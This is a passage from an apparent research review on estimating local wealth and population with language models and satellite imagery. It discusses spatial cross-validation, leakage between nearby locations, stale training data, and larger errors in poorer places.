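In spatial cross-validation, researchers withhold one area at a time and test on it. The areas can be grid squares or administrative units, and some versions also remove training places within a set distance of the test places. *CITYREP* (2026) compares 11 ways of representing urban areas as vectors. It divides each city into a 10 × 10 grid and assigns each block entirely to training, validation or testing. Random splits gave higher scores and changed the methods' ranking. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) found that most predictors of US county data did worst when whole states were withheld, because withholding single counties still left similar neighbours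 in the training set.

The African wealth estimates show the same effect. For satellite images, R² fell from 0.634 on the random split to 0.446 on countries absent from the training set, and the methods that used language models also lost the most accuracy on this test. Buckmann and colleagues withheld states to guard against the problem. Manvi and colleagues checked that no location was in both the training and test sets, but they don't describe separating the sets geographically. With 10,000 training examples, averaging the values at the five nearest locations gave an r² of 0.59 for household wealth, compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5, so much of that score could be obtained from nearby locations alone.

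*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) warns that spatial cross-validation can make a method look worse than it is when the real task is to fill gaps between surveyed places. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) recommends matching the test to the intended use. A random split may be realistic for a country with a survey in every district, but the test should withhold whole countries if the estimates are meant for a country with no survey.

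Like the held-out region tests of coordinate probes, spatial cross-validation withholds a region only from the regression. The language model was still trained on text about that region. A convincing test of estimates for unsurveyed places would have to use figures that are newer than the model's training data and come from a region left out when fitting the regression.

### Outdated information and errors in poor places

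Most text about a town was written years ago, so a model may still associate a mining town with good wages long after the mine has closed. Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested their method on survey years that were not used to train the regression, and found that accuracy fell only slightly. But rich places tend to stay rich, so a method that ignored the year could still rank them well. Predicting change is harder. For US counties, the probe used by Buckmann and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.87 for population but only 0.52 for the change in population since the previous year.

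Errors also tend to be larger in poorer places. With 10,000 training examples, GPT-3.5's average error for household wealth was 0.98 rating points in the poorer half of locations and 0.88 in the richer half. Manvi and colleagues describe this difference as preliminary evidence of bias, and it is consistent with the regional gaps in factual knowledge that audits have found.

Regression pulls estimates of wealth towards the average, just as it does decoded latitudes, so errors would be related to poverty even if a model knew all places equally well. A government that used these estimates to distribute aid would overestimate the wealth of its poorest villages. Reporting the average error separately for the poorest fifth of places would reveal this bias, which a single R² does not show.

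### Useful estimates without a coordinate map

The results show that language models hold a great deal of information about places, including many that few people write about, and that some of this information does not appear in their direct answers. The results are much weaker evidence of how that information is arranged. A model could estimate the density of Midtown Manhattan without representing where Midtown is, because texts about Midtown mention skyscrapers and crowds, or because it has memorised the figure. In GeoLLM's tests, GPT-3.5 did almost as well without coordinates but poorly with coordinates alone, which suggests that it relied more on names than on positions. The spatial arrangement in the prompt comes from OpenStreetMap rather than from the model.

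Shuffling the distances and directions of the ten nearby places while keeping their names would show whether the model uses that arrangement. If the estimates stayed as accurate, the model would be relying on the names. A harder test would leave out the address and give only the distances and directions to three well-known cities several hundred kilometres away. The model would then have to work out the location before it could use anything it learned about the area in training.
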